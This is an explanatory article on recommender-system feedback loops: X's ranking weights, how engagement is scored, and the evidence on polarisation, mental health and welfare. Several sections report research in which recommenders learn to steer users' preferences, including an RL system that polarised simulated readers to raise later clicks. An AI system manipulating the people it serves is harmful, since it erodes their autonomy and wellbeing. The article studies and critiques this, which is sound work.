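# Recommender-system feedback loops and their effects on work, mental health and democracy

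## How a recommender learns from its users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting what the user will do with them. The items can be posts, videos, products, jobs or other people's accounts. The predictions come from records of engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Since people can only act on what the system shows them, its output shapes the records it learns from next, creating a feedback loop. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about whether this loop narrows what people consume, hardens their politics, harms their mental health or worsens the terms on which they work.

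The loop is easiest to follow on X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of its ranking code. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the first release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) and found that the system was standard and similar to those most major platforms use.

### One refresh of the feed

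When a user opens the app, they see an algorithmic feed by default, which ranks posts by predicted engagement. A chronological feed would show posts from followed accounts, newest first. To build the algorithmic feed, the system loads the user's recent actions and the accounts they follow, then gathers a few thousand candidate posts.

X (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts in the documentation for its May 2026 code. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search across everyone else's posts. For this search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by blocked authors or containing muted words.

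A larger neural network then takes the user's history together with each candidate and estimates the probability of each action the user might take, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting, blocking or reporting. A developer traced a request through the August 2026 code with an AI's help and counted about sixty such predictions per post (*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, 2026). The system combines each post's predictions into a ranking score, adjusts the scores for variety and other aims, and picks the top 50 posts. The user gets 35 of them. The other 15 are spares, because a final check for spam, violence and similar content removes some posts after ranking.

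The system logs what the user does after seeing each post. Each displayed post and the user's response become a training example, even when the user does nothing. Twitter's 2023 ranking model had about 48 million parameters and trained continuously on such interactions, according to Shaped's *X's Open Source Algorithm*.

### The ranking score

For user *u* and item *i*, the core of the score is a weighted sum over possible actions *a*:

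$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,i)$$

The model learns the probabilities from data. The company's staff set the weights.

Twitter first published its weights in spring 2023 and soon revised them. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an early analysis from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts. In the revised file, according to the software vendor PostEverywhere, a reply counted for 13.5, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5.

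Under the revised weights, counting only likes and replies, a friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. A provocation from a politician the user doesn't follow, with a 3% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, would score 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.69. The provocation would rank higher, though the user is less than a third as likely to like it.

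Suppose the user now replies angrily to the politician. The log records a reply, and the formula has no term for its tone. The friend's next photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.32. Without the angry reply, the politician's next provocation would have had chances of 1% and 2%, scored 0.275 and ranked second. With it, the estimated chance of another reply rises to, say, 4%, so the provocation scores 0.005 + 0.54 = 0.545 and ranks first.

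These probabilities are invented, but the mechanism is real. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). If the user had tapped "not interested" instead, the 2023 weight of −74 on negative feedback would have lowered the scores of such posts. Even with a 4% chance of a reply, a predicted 0.5% chance that the user will reject the post subtracts 0.37 from its score, which leaves the provocation at 0.175, below the photo.

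The reply enters the user's history, which the model takes as input, so it can alter predictions before any retraining. An immediate refresh may still change nothing, because the August 2026 code can reuse a pool of scored posts for three minutes. Retraining later changes the model itself, including its predictions for other people.

X published new code in January 2026, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported, and an update in May. The documentation for the May version gave the formula without numerical weights. X published the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report. The weights have kept changing since then. The newest figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by the commentator Mick, who reads each release with an AI model and posted these figures around the start of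 December 2026.

| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | not given |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 13.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | no such term | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The August weights change the result of the first example. If the friend and the user follow each other, the photo now scores 0.05 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.25. The politician's post scores 0.015 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.265, but another rule multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, which lowers it to about 0.20. The photo ranks above the post because a few numbers in a configuration file changed, while the users and the predictions stayed the same.

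These weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The claim, which spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is therefore mistaken. Rare actions also need large weights to have any noticeable effect on the score. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the reach, because reach depends on how users react in round after round. Outsiders also cannot fully confirm that the public settings match the live ones, and Mick found one switch missing from the published code.

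### Three loops

A recommender model is trained on users' behaviour, its recommendations shape what users do next, and producers learn what to make from the rewards of reaching a larger audience. These are separate processes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A recommender learns from what its users do, but its log contains reactions only to posts that it displayed. A post that nobody sees produces no data, so if the model underestimates a post, the mistake can persist. X's August code partly compensates by occasionally lifting a post with few views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in the feed.

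It is harder to establish how far the model shapes behaviour. It must do so in a trivial sense, because nobody replies to a post they never see. But the user in the example could end up replying to politicians every day without any change in what they want. To claim a preference shift is to make the stronger claim that what the system showed a user changed what they want. Some researchers have modelled how a recommender could learn to cause such a shift.

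Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, divide the cycle into what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. The algorithm governs only how engagement affects what people are shown. Human psychology and the rest of society govern how what people see affects what they think, and how what they think affects what they engage with. They found evidence for every step in at least some setting, usually with small or context-dependent effects, but no study of real users that linked the steps using consistent measures. They expect any such loop to level off because people have limited time and other sources of information, and many systems deliberately mix in variety.

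Producers, meanwhile, watch which posts get seen. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academic and industry experts, notes that creators ask their followers for likes or direct messages because they believe these raise their posts' ranking. Mick's thread, for example, gives people who want an audience long lists of what the algorithm promotes and demotes. X has responded by labelling posts that fish for replies, and its code describes a rule under which predicted replies to such posts add nothing to their score. This loop reaches people whom the other two barely touch, because even a user who never replies scrolls through posts written to provoke replies.

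### The next action and the long run

The ranking score estimates what a user will do on seeing a particular post, but not whether they will come back tomorrow. A recommender designed to maximise long-run use instead chooses what to show now so that total future engagement is as large as possible.

The two aims can favour different feeds. Suppose a feed full of posts like the provocation yields expected engagement of 0.69 a day, with a 20% chance after each day that the user leaves for good. A calmer feed, full of posts like the photo, yields 0.185 a day with a 5% chance of leaving. Expected total engagement is the daily yield divided by the chance of leaving, which gives 0.69 / 0.20 = 3.45 for the provocative feed and 0.185 / 0.05 = 3.7 for the calmer one. A system that ranks by the next action therefore picks the provocative feed, while one that maximises long-run use picks the calmer feed.

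Training a recommender over a longer horizon is sometimes justified. But training on delayed rewards, usually through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward signal), would favour anything that keeps people coming back, which could include giving them better posts or changing their habits or tastes. People can also return every day for years to something they would rather give up. Moehring and colleagues therefore define long-term user value by people's considered preferences and aspirations rather than by how long they stay.

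A company can pursue long-term goals without such training, because its staff can test changes and adjust the weights. Whether this works depends largely on how long the tests last. Moehring and colleagues observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. They propose holdout experiments, in which a group of users gets no design changes for at least 12 months so that slower effects have time to appear.

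### What counts as evidence

Claims about these loops rest on four kinds of evidence, and much of the disagreement comes from asking one kind to do another's job.

In a simulation, researchers write down rules for how users and a recommender respond to each other and run the cycle many times. This can show that a mechanism is possible and which assumptions it needs, but not that real people follow the rules. By 2023, when Stray and colleagues surveyed the field, a study by researchers at the AI company DeepMind had modeled every step of the cycle, but only in simulation.

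An audit records what a system shows to real or simulated users, without access to its internals. On YouTube and TikTok, automated accounts that "watched" one type of video received more of it. Such accounts behave more rigidly than people do and can greatly overstate how much extreme material a person would see. Recording real users' feeds through a browser extension avoids this problem, but without random assignment it is hard to separate the algorithm's contribution from the user's. Neither kind of audit measures how the content affects the person who sees it.

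A randomised experiment assigns people to different feeds by chance, so any difference between the groups beyond chance variation is an effect of the feed. Facebook has run large experiments of this kind, including one that changed the emotional tone of users' feeds and measured the emotion in their own posts. These experiments miss effects that depend on things they hold constant. If a few thousand people get a new ranking while millions keep the old one, producers have no reason to change what they make, so the result leaves out the producers' feedback loop.

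Internal company research can combine full logs with random assignment on the live platform, while outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to release or an employee leaks. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that its research had found engagement rising as content approached the limit of what the rules allowed, even when people said afterwards that they disliked it. Outsiders probably could not have obtained this valuable finding themselves, but it came with the company's own explanation, that the pattern was natural. Moehring and colleagues accept that the pattern exists but dispute that it is natural, because the ranking itself gives creators a reason to produce material near the limit.

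Researchers often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on an outcome. The effect is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 20, an effect of 0.1 SD is two points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and the two groups' scores still overlap by about 96%. No one would notice such a shift in a friend. A study needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a null result from a few hundred volunteers is weak evidence against an effect this small.

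Across a large population the same shift can matter. If a problem counts as severe when someone scores more than two SD above the original average, about 2.3% of people start out past that point. Moving everyone up by 0.1 SD raises the share to 2.9%, or about 6,000 more people in every million. A study would also report an average shift of 0.1 SD if the feed had no effect on nine users in ten and moved the tenth by a full SD. Stray and colleagues think the effects may follow a similar pattern, small for most people and large for a few.

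## The view that recommenders learn to change their users

The best-known argument that recommenders cause preference shifts comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers a system whose only goal is to get clicks. It can get more of them by finding out what a user likes, or by turning the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so a system that learns by trial and error would learn to push people towards the extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

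*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people set a fixed objective and the machine finds whatever means achieve it. A count of clicks does not measure whether users' tastes remain their own, so an objective based on clicks does nothing to protect those tastes. Russell worries that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does. The argument does not require software that understands politics or wishes to influence anyone. In a later statement to the US Senate, Russell listed the moulding of preferences among the risks of current AI systems.

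Russell is right only if what people see changes what they want, and some of the people who change then engage more than before. Training must also credit that later increase to the recommendation that caused it. Some of the formal work examines how far tastes could drift, and the rest covers when training would reward the drift.

### A two-round example

Suppose a system can show a user item A or item B. Item A yields engagement of 0.5 in each of two rounds, for a total of 1.0. Item B yields 0.4 in the first round but changes the user so that the second yields 0.7, for a total of 1.1. A short-sighted system, which counts only the current round, picks A, while a far-sighted system, which counts both rounds, picks B.

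The far-sighted system can still choose B if it gives future engagement less weight than present engagement. If it multiplies next-round engagement by a discount factor γ, A is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ and B is worth 0.4 + 0.7γ, so B is worth more whenever γ is above 0.5.

If B left the user unchanged, the system would get 0.4 from B and at most 0.5 in the next round, for a total of 0.9, so even the far-sighted system would go back to A. It chose B only because B changes the user. In the earlier example of the provocative and calm feeds, by contrast, nobody's tastes had to change.

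### How far tastes could drift

Researchers at DeepMind and Facebook have modelled users whose tastes shift slightly with each recommendation. Most of the recommenders in these models serve whatever the user currently seems to like, without considering future effects.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item as a number μ, positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. They call the interest degenerate if it moves without limit from where it started. In the simplest version, each showing of the item changes the interest by a fixed rule:

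$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

If *k* is positive, the more a user likes an item, the more each showing increases their interest. With *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, an interest of 1 grows to about 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing exponentially. If *k* is −0.1, the user slowly tires of the item, and the interest falls to about 0.35 after ten showings and continues toward zero. Whether there is a runaway loop therefore depends on whether exposure strengthens or weakens an interest, which is a fact about people that mathematics alone cannot establish.

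Their theorems allow for chance. Suppose a system keeps showing the same item forever, and there is some level of interest at or above which a rise is always possible and at or below which a fall is always possible. Then, given a technical continuity condition, the interest will sooner or later pass any limit. Jiang and colleagues call this weak degeneracy. The conditions are mild enough to cover even a user who usually tires of the item, because a long enough run of chance will carry the interest past the limit before it comes back. Strong degeneracy, in which the interest eventually stays beyond any limit, also requires that each step have a bounded size and that an already extreme interest move further out on average by at least some fixed amount.

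Jiang and colleagues also simulated a system that showed a user five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by a small amount, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. For about half the items, clicking made the user less interested. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed to the few items whose appeal grew most with clicks. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but much more slowly.

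In the simulation, users drifted fastest under a recommender that knew in advance how strongly each item reinforced itself and always showed the strongest. The same recommender also maximised clicks over the long run, and this combination is the closest the study comes to Russell's claim.

A steady supply of new items, combined with continual random exploration, could stop the drift, except with recommenders that already knew the user's interests or how those interests would change. Real feeds get new posts every second, but that may not be enough, because an "item" in this model can also be a category, and a category such as diet videos can stay in someone's feed for years.

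Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, reached a similar result at Facebook with a more realistic recommender. It scores each item by how much the user is expected to like it, based on patterns in past reactions, then picks items partly at random, with better odds for higher scores. They assume that users drift slightly towards recommended items they already like and away from those they don't. Even when this drift is mild, preferences in the model never settle, and a slight liking for one category can grow until that category fills the feed. The effect is stronger the more strictly the system favours its top-scoring items. The same can happen with harmful content that makes up only a small share of what is available, provided the user already has some liking for it.

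They also report an experiment on a large video platform that ranked borderline nudity lower for users who consistently saw a lot of it. Overall engagement rose by 2%. If the system had shaped these users for maximum engagement, showing them less of this material should have lowered engagement. It seems more likely that the ranker had relied too heavily on past clicks.

High ratings are also poor evidence that a system has found what people want. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) analyses a model in which repeatedly showing a user one item aligns their preferences with it, as long as they initially liked it at all. A system can then earn nearly perfect ratings by repeatedly showing almost any item the user mildly likes.

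The drift in all these models depends on users not resisting it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their preferences. Under certain conditions, recommendations have no direct long-run effect on these people's opinions, and they can be better off as a result, even though they consume less.

### Systems that learn to steer

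Drift can be a side effect of serving people what they like. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use "user tampering" for a more directed effect, in which a system trained on long-run engagement learns to change people's opinions because the change brings in more engagement later.

On this view, a recommendation can lead to rewards by two routes. It can prompt a click, which earns a reward, as the designers intended. It can also alter the user's opinions, which affects later clicks and therefore later rewards. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the total reward, by either route. Designers cannot easily block the second route, because a system that gets no information about users' reactions cannot learn to recommend anything.

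This only makes tampering possible. To decide whether a given system exploits it, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare it with an imaginary twin, trained the same way but in a world where recommendations cannot affect what users want later. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real system exploits tampering. The far-sighted system in the two-round example meets this definition, since it picks B and its twin would pick A.

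They then trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on simulated news readers. In each run it made 30 recommendations to one reader, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made readers more partisan, which raised their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%.

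With left-wing readers, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the run showing centrist and left-wing articles to identify the reader's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to a reader who was now more left-wing. For the strong left reader, each right-wing article got 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, but each later left-wing article could gain up to 0.35. The system did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it did not use the strategy on centrists because it could not shift them. It used the same strategy on readers who were not included in its training.

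The simulated readers polarised because Kasirzadeh and Evans built that in, citing evidence that exposure to opposing views can harden people's own. The simulation therefore doesn't show how strongly real readers react. It does show that an ordinary algorithm learned to use the effect without any built-in information that opinions could change. Training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy, even though a crude strategy of recommending at random for ten rounds and then sticking with the best source earned similar rewards.

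A company might be able to catch such behaviour before releasing a system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022), including Dragan and Russell, propose training a model on logs of what people saw and chose, then using it to estimate how their preferences changed and simulate how they would change under a new recommender. To judge whether a shift is worrying, they estimate how much a person would value the items they end up choosing if they still had their original preferences, and how much if they had the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

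They tested this on simulated users whose tastes drift towards those they expect the feed to serve well, an assumption borrowed from economics. Users with particular tastes also chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The simulation therefore assumed Russell's premise about predictable users. The figures below show total engagement, as valued by each set of preferences.

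| Preferences used to value the choices | Short-sighted system | Far-sighted system | Far-sighted system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement, but what it led people to choose was worth nothing by their original standards. The short-sighted system pushed people less far in the same direction, so a short horizon does not guarantee that preferences will stay the same. Adding the other two measures to the training reward kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, though it comes to about 30%. The penalty also treats a taste that someone is glad to have acquired the same as one they would regret.

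Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on the incentive to change its users, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like that. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### The objection that rankers predict only the next action

Many deployed rankers do not plan ahead. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes a weighted average of predicted engagement, much like X's score, as the core of ranking on most social platforms. *RecoMind* (2025) points out that switching to reinforcement learning is costly and risky for a company with a working system. A ranker that accounts for nothing beyond the next click will pick A every time, because the later gain from a changed user cannot affect what it shows.

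This objection is weaker than it was a few years ago. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest now uses signals of long-run engagement and retention in several parts of its service. One signal rewards recommendations that lead people to use the site for something beyond their established interests. The system is therefore rewarded when users' habits change, although in this case they change towards more variety.

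More importantly, the ranker is only one part of what decides the feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report by academics and platform staff, distinguishes the ranking score from the targets that companies use to choose between versions of a system. Tests before a launch usually last one or two weeks. Teams may also have goals measured with holdout experiments over six to twelve months. Company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users, are at the top.

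Suppose a company tests two versions of its ranking, one favouring A and the other favouring B. The A version leads 0.5 to 0.4 after one round, but the B version leads 1.1 to 1.0 after two. If the company waits for the second result, it will launch the B version, even if its ranker predicts only the next action and nobody there knows that B changes people.

When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The longer test favoured what most people would call the better feed, so selecting for long-run use does not necessarily make feeds worse. It is unclear from these figures whether viewers' tastes had changed or fewer viewers had left.

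Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed experimentally how selection can undo short-sightedness. They call an incentive hidden if a system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect, and the plain learners almost always did.

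Krueger and colleagues then trained many such learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained to maximise only its points in the current round. Those that happened to cooperate tended to collect more points, so they survived and spread, and large populations often ended up cooperating even though the reward had not changed. This far-sighted behaviour is harmless in the game, but the same process would favour a recommender that gave up clicks now to make its users more profitable later.

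The same pattern appeared in a toy news recommender, where showing an article raised interest in its topic and how often users came back depended on how much they liked the top article. Selection between learners made predictions accurate sooner, and also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time. A proposed fix moves learners between groups of users so that none benefits from the changes it caused. It worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

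Retraining can have a similar effect even without this kind of selection. In the game, one short-sighted learning method kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, because its past choices had left a misleading pattern in its data. The two-round example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose half of B's logged showings are first showings, with engagement of 0.4, and half are later showings to users whom B has already changed, with engagement of 0.7. B then averages 0.55 against A's 0.5. A ranker that cannot tell the two groups apart will predict more engagement from B and show it to everyone. A ranker that uses each person's history, as X's does, can tell them apart, and would go on showing A to newcomers and B to people whom B has already changed.

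The reply to the objection therefore works, but it supports a weaker claim than Russell's. Krueger and colleagues' selection process repeatedly copied whole sets of learned parameters, while a company compares a limited number of versions. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can test only a small subset of the possible weights, and that ranking changes seldom move attitudes enough for typical experiments to detect. Through product tests, a company could plausibly end up choosing a setting that gives replies more weight and happens to make the average user a little angrier. It is much less likely to find a strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, which depends on identifying a particular person as left-wing and then showing them right-wing articles for a while.

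### Telling influence from prediction

If a user's feed and opinions both become more extreme, the system may have changed the user, or it may have responded to changes that began elsewhere. In an online discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one commenter proposed distinguishing these explanations by asking whether training would still produce a system that shows as much extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks.

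This is close to the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, and a company could attempt it. The company would fit a model of its users to its logs, then train the recommender twice on simulated users, once with tastes that respond to the feed and once with tastes that stay fixed. If both runs produce the same recommendations, the system is only predicting. However, the result would be only as reliable as the user model, which is fitted to logs that record choices rather than preferences.

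The logs might also contain a more direct sign that a recommender has learned to change its users. A ranker that only predicts will show some low-scoring items as experiments or because of a rule about variety, but it should experiment less as its predictions about a person improve. A system would look suspicious if it kept showing low-scoring items of one kind to people whose tastes it already predicted well, and those people's engagement later rose.

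It is hard to show that users have changed, because the system is changing too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment with a temporary campaign that showed people content their feeds had rarely included. The campaign had a lasting effect on their feeds because the system had learned from their responses. They may have liked this content all along, but the system had too little data to predict that. One clue is which users' feeds changed most, since learning by the system should have its largest effects on users for whom its predictions were still uncertain.

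To isolate a shift in preferences, researchers could randomly assign people to different rankings for several months, then move everyone to the same non-learning feed and compare what they choose and what they say they want. Any remaining difference between the groups would be in the people rather than in their feeds. The researchers would also have to follow people who quit, because a system can end up with more predictable users by driving less predictable ones away.

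Even a lasting difference between the groups would not show that training had favoured it, because Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted system also shifted its users. To test whether training favours such shifts, the groups should differ only in how far ahead the company trained or tested the system they used. If Russell is right, people who used the system with the longer horizon should then make more predictable choices on the common feed.

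## The view that recommenders optimise the wrong measure

Russell's argument depends on users changing. Other critics think a recommender can serve people badly even if their tastes stay the same, because engagement is a poor measure of what people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that someone may reply to a post because it made them angry, click on it only to find out what it is, or watch a video out of temptation. A recommender could predict all three actions perfectly and still pick posts the person would rather not have seen.

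Jonathan Stray, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, holds this view, as do Moehring and colleagues, the working group the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened to write *Better Feeds*. They object to what the system tries to maximise but defend personalisation, since a feed can just as well be fitted to what people say they want.

Early recommenders often ranked by predicted clicks, which rewarded catchy headlines regardless of the story's quality. Cunningham and colleagues recount that when YouTube added watch time to its target in 2012, clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn in *What are you optimizing for?* that maximising time in the app may produce less clickbait but more addiction.

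### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turn the argument into a mathematical model. They assume a company that wants only to make its users better off but can see only how long they stay. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

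The user in the model has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and goes through a feed one item at a time. Four quantities decide what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, as long as that self still wants more.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
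- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to continue. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how visits tend to go.

On average, the user wants 1/(1−*q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. Impulse then carries the user through another *p*/(1−*p*) items, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. This gives

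$$\text{items per visit}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\quad \text{welfare}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

Suppose someone opens the app for one thing, such as a friend's news, so *q* is 0, and let *W* be 1. The average visit then lasts 1/(1−*p*) items, and welfare is *v* − 1/(1−*p*). If the probability of continuing on impulse is 0.5, the user sees two items on average and welfare is *v* − 2. If it is 0.9, the user sees ten and welfare is *v* − 10. A product test would record five times the engagement in the second case, though the user is worse off by eight. Stopping after the first item would have given the user *v* − 1, more than in either case.

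The extra items do harm because they are worth less to the user than the time they take. Kleinberg and colleagues value them at zero and count only the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones. If the pleasure of the extra items counts for something, the loss is smaller, and if each one is worth more than *W*, there is no loss.

Moreish items may also be worth more. The table compares a feed in which every item is worth 12 with one in which an item's value rises with its moreishness, from 12 to nearly 16 (*v* = 12 + 4*p*).

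| Chance that impulse continues | Items per visit | Welfare if value is fixed | Welfare if value rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, some moreishness is good for the user and a lot is bad, but engagement rises with each row from the first to the third. With value fixed, engagement peaks at twelve items per visit, where welfare reaches zero. If the company increases moreishness any further, the user quits abruptly.

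A company can't tell from the length of visits which situation it is in. If impulse plays no part but the deliberate self wants more with probability 0.9, visit lengths have the same distribution as when impulse continues with probability 0.9, again averaging ten items. But with *v* at 12, welfare is 110 instead of 2.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can differ from the best one for only two reasons. It may trigger a stronger impulse to keep consuming, or it may hold people's interest for longer with less valuable items, like a long series of tutorials where a short one would do. The second can happen without any impulse. For example, if each item takes up time worth 1, a user who wants two items worth 5 each gains 8, while one whose interest stretches over five items worth 2 each gains 5.

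Engagement is a good guide to what users value when no item strongly tempts them to keep going and all items are about equally valuable. If every item is worth about 12 and the chance of continuing on impulse is never more than 5%, maximising engagement leaves the user worse off by at most about 0.6. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. The theorems don't establish how much of any real feed is like this.

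### Selecting hard on an imperfect measure

A measure can work well for ordinary posts and badly for the few that reach the top of a feed. Suppose a post's engagement score is its value to the user plus some unrelated appeal, such as shock, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of a high-scoring post's lead over the average post then comes from value and half from shock. The best-scoring of 10 posts will have a score about 2.2 above average and a value about 1.1 above average. For the best-scoring of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3, so the gap between score and value is about twice as large.

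The user still gains in this example, so an imperfect measure isn't enough to cause harm. Selecting hard on the measure makes a feed worse when the other appeal comes at the expense of value, and fails to improve it when extreme shock is much more common than extreme value. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found a pattern of the harmful kind, in which users were less likely than average to call posts with very high reach good for the world and more likely to call them bad for the world, especially posts in the top 1–2%. Whether a post is good for the world isn't quite the same question as whether it is good for the person reading it.

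The producers' feedback loop can widen the gap further. In an example from *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators can earn retweets by improving their posts or, with less effort, by making them more offensive. Offensiveness might, for instance, earn five times as many retweets for the same effort. Retweets may therefore stop being a reasonable sign of quality once the ranking rewards them. This would be a case of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target.

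Facebook, like YouTube with tabloid-style videos, found that short and long tests can give different results. For a random group of users, it removed some of the quality terms from the ranking, mainly the penalties for clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

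### The case for engagement data

Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users returned substantially less. Returning the next day is a more considered choice than watching the next video. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, notes that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, though it makes no precise claim about welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings brought shoppers substantial but uneven gains over bestseller lists. The experiment estimated consumer surplus, which economists usually infer from people's choices, so it can't show whether those choices are a good guide to welfare.

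Retention is better evidence than time spent, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it shows only that users gain more from visiting than from staying away. A user who sees ten items when *v* is 12 keeps coming back for a gain of 2, even though a gain of 11 was possible.

The practical case for using engagement is stronger. A platform gets engagement data on almost everything it shows, within seconds, while surveys reach a small fraction of users and posts. Companies therefore train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation.

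Survey answers can be hard to interpret. People respond differently when asked if they like a post than when asked if it is good for the world. On five-point scales they mostly choose 4 or 5, which may be why YouTube has used a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". They may also answer as the person they would like to be. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them joined Netflix when it still sent DVDs by post, first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later.

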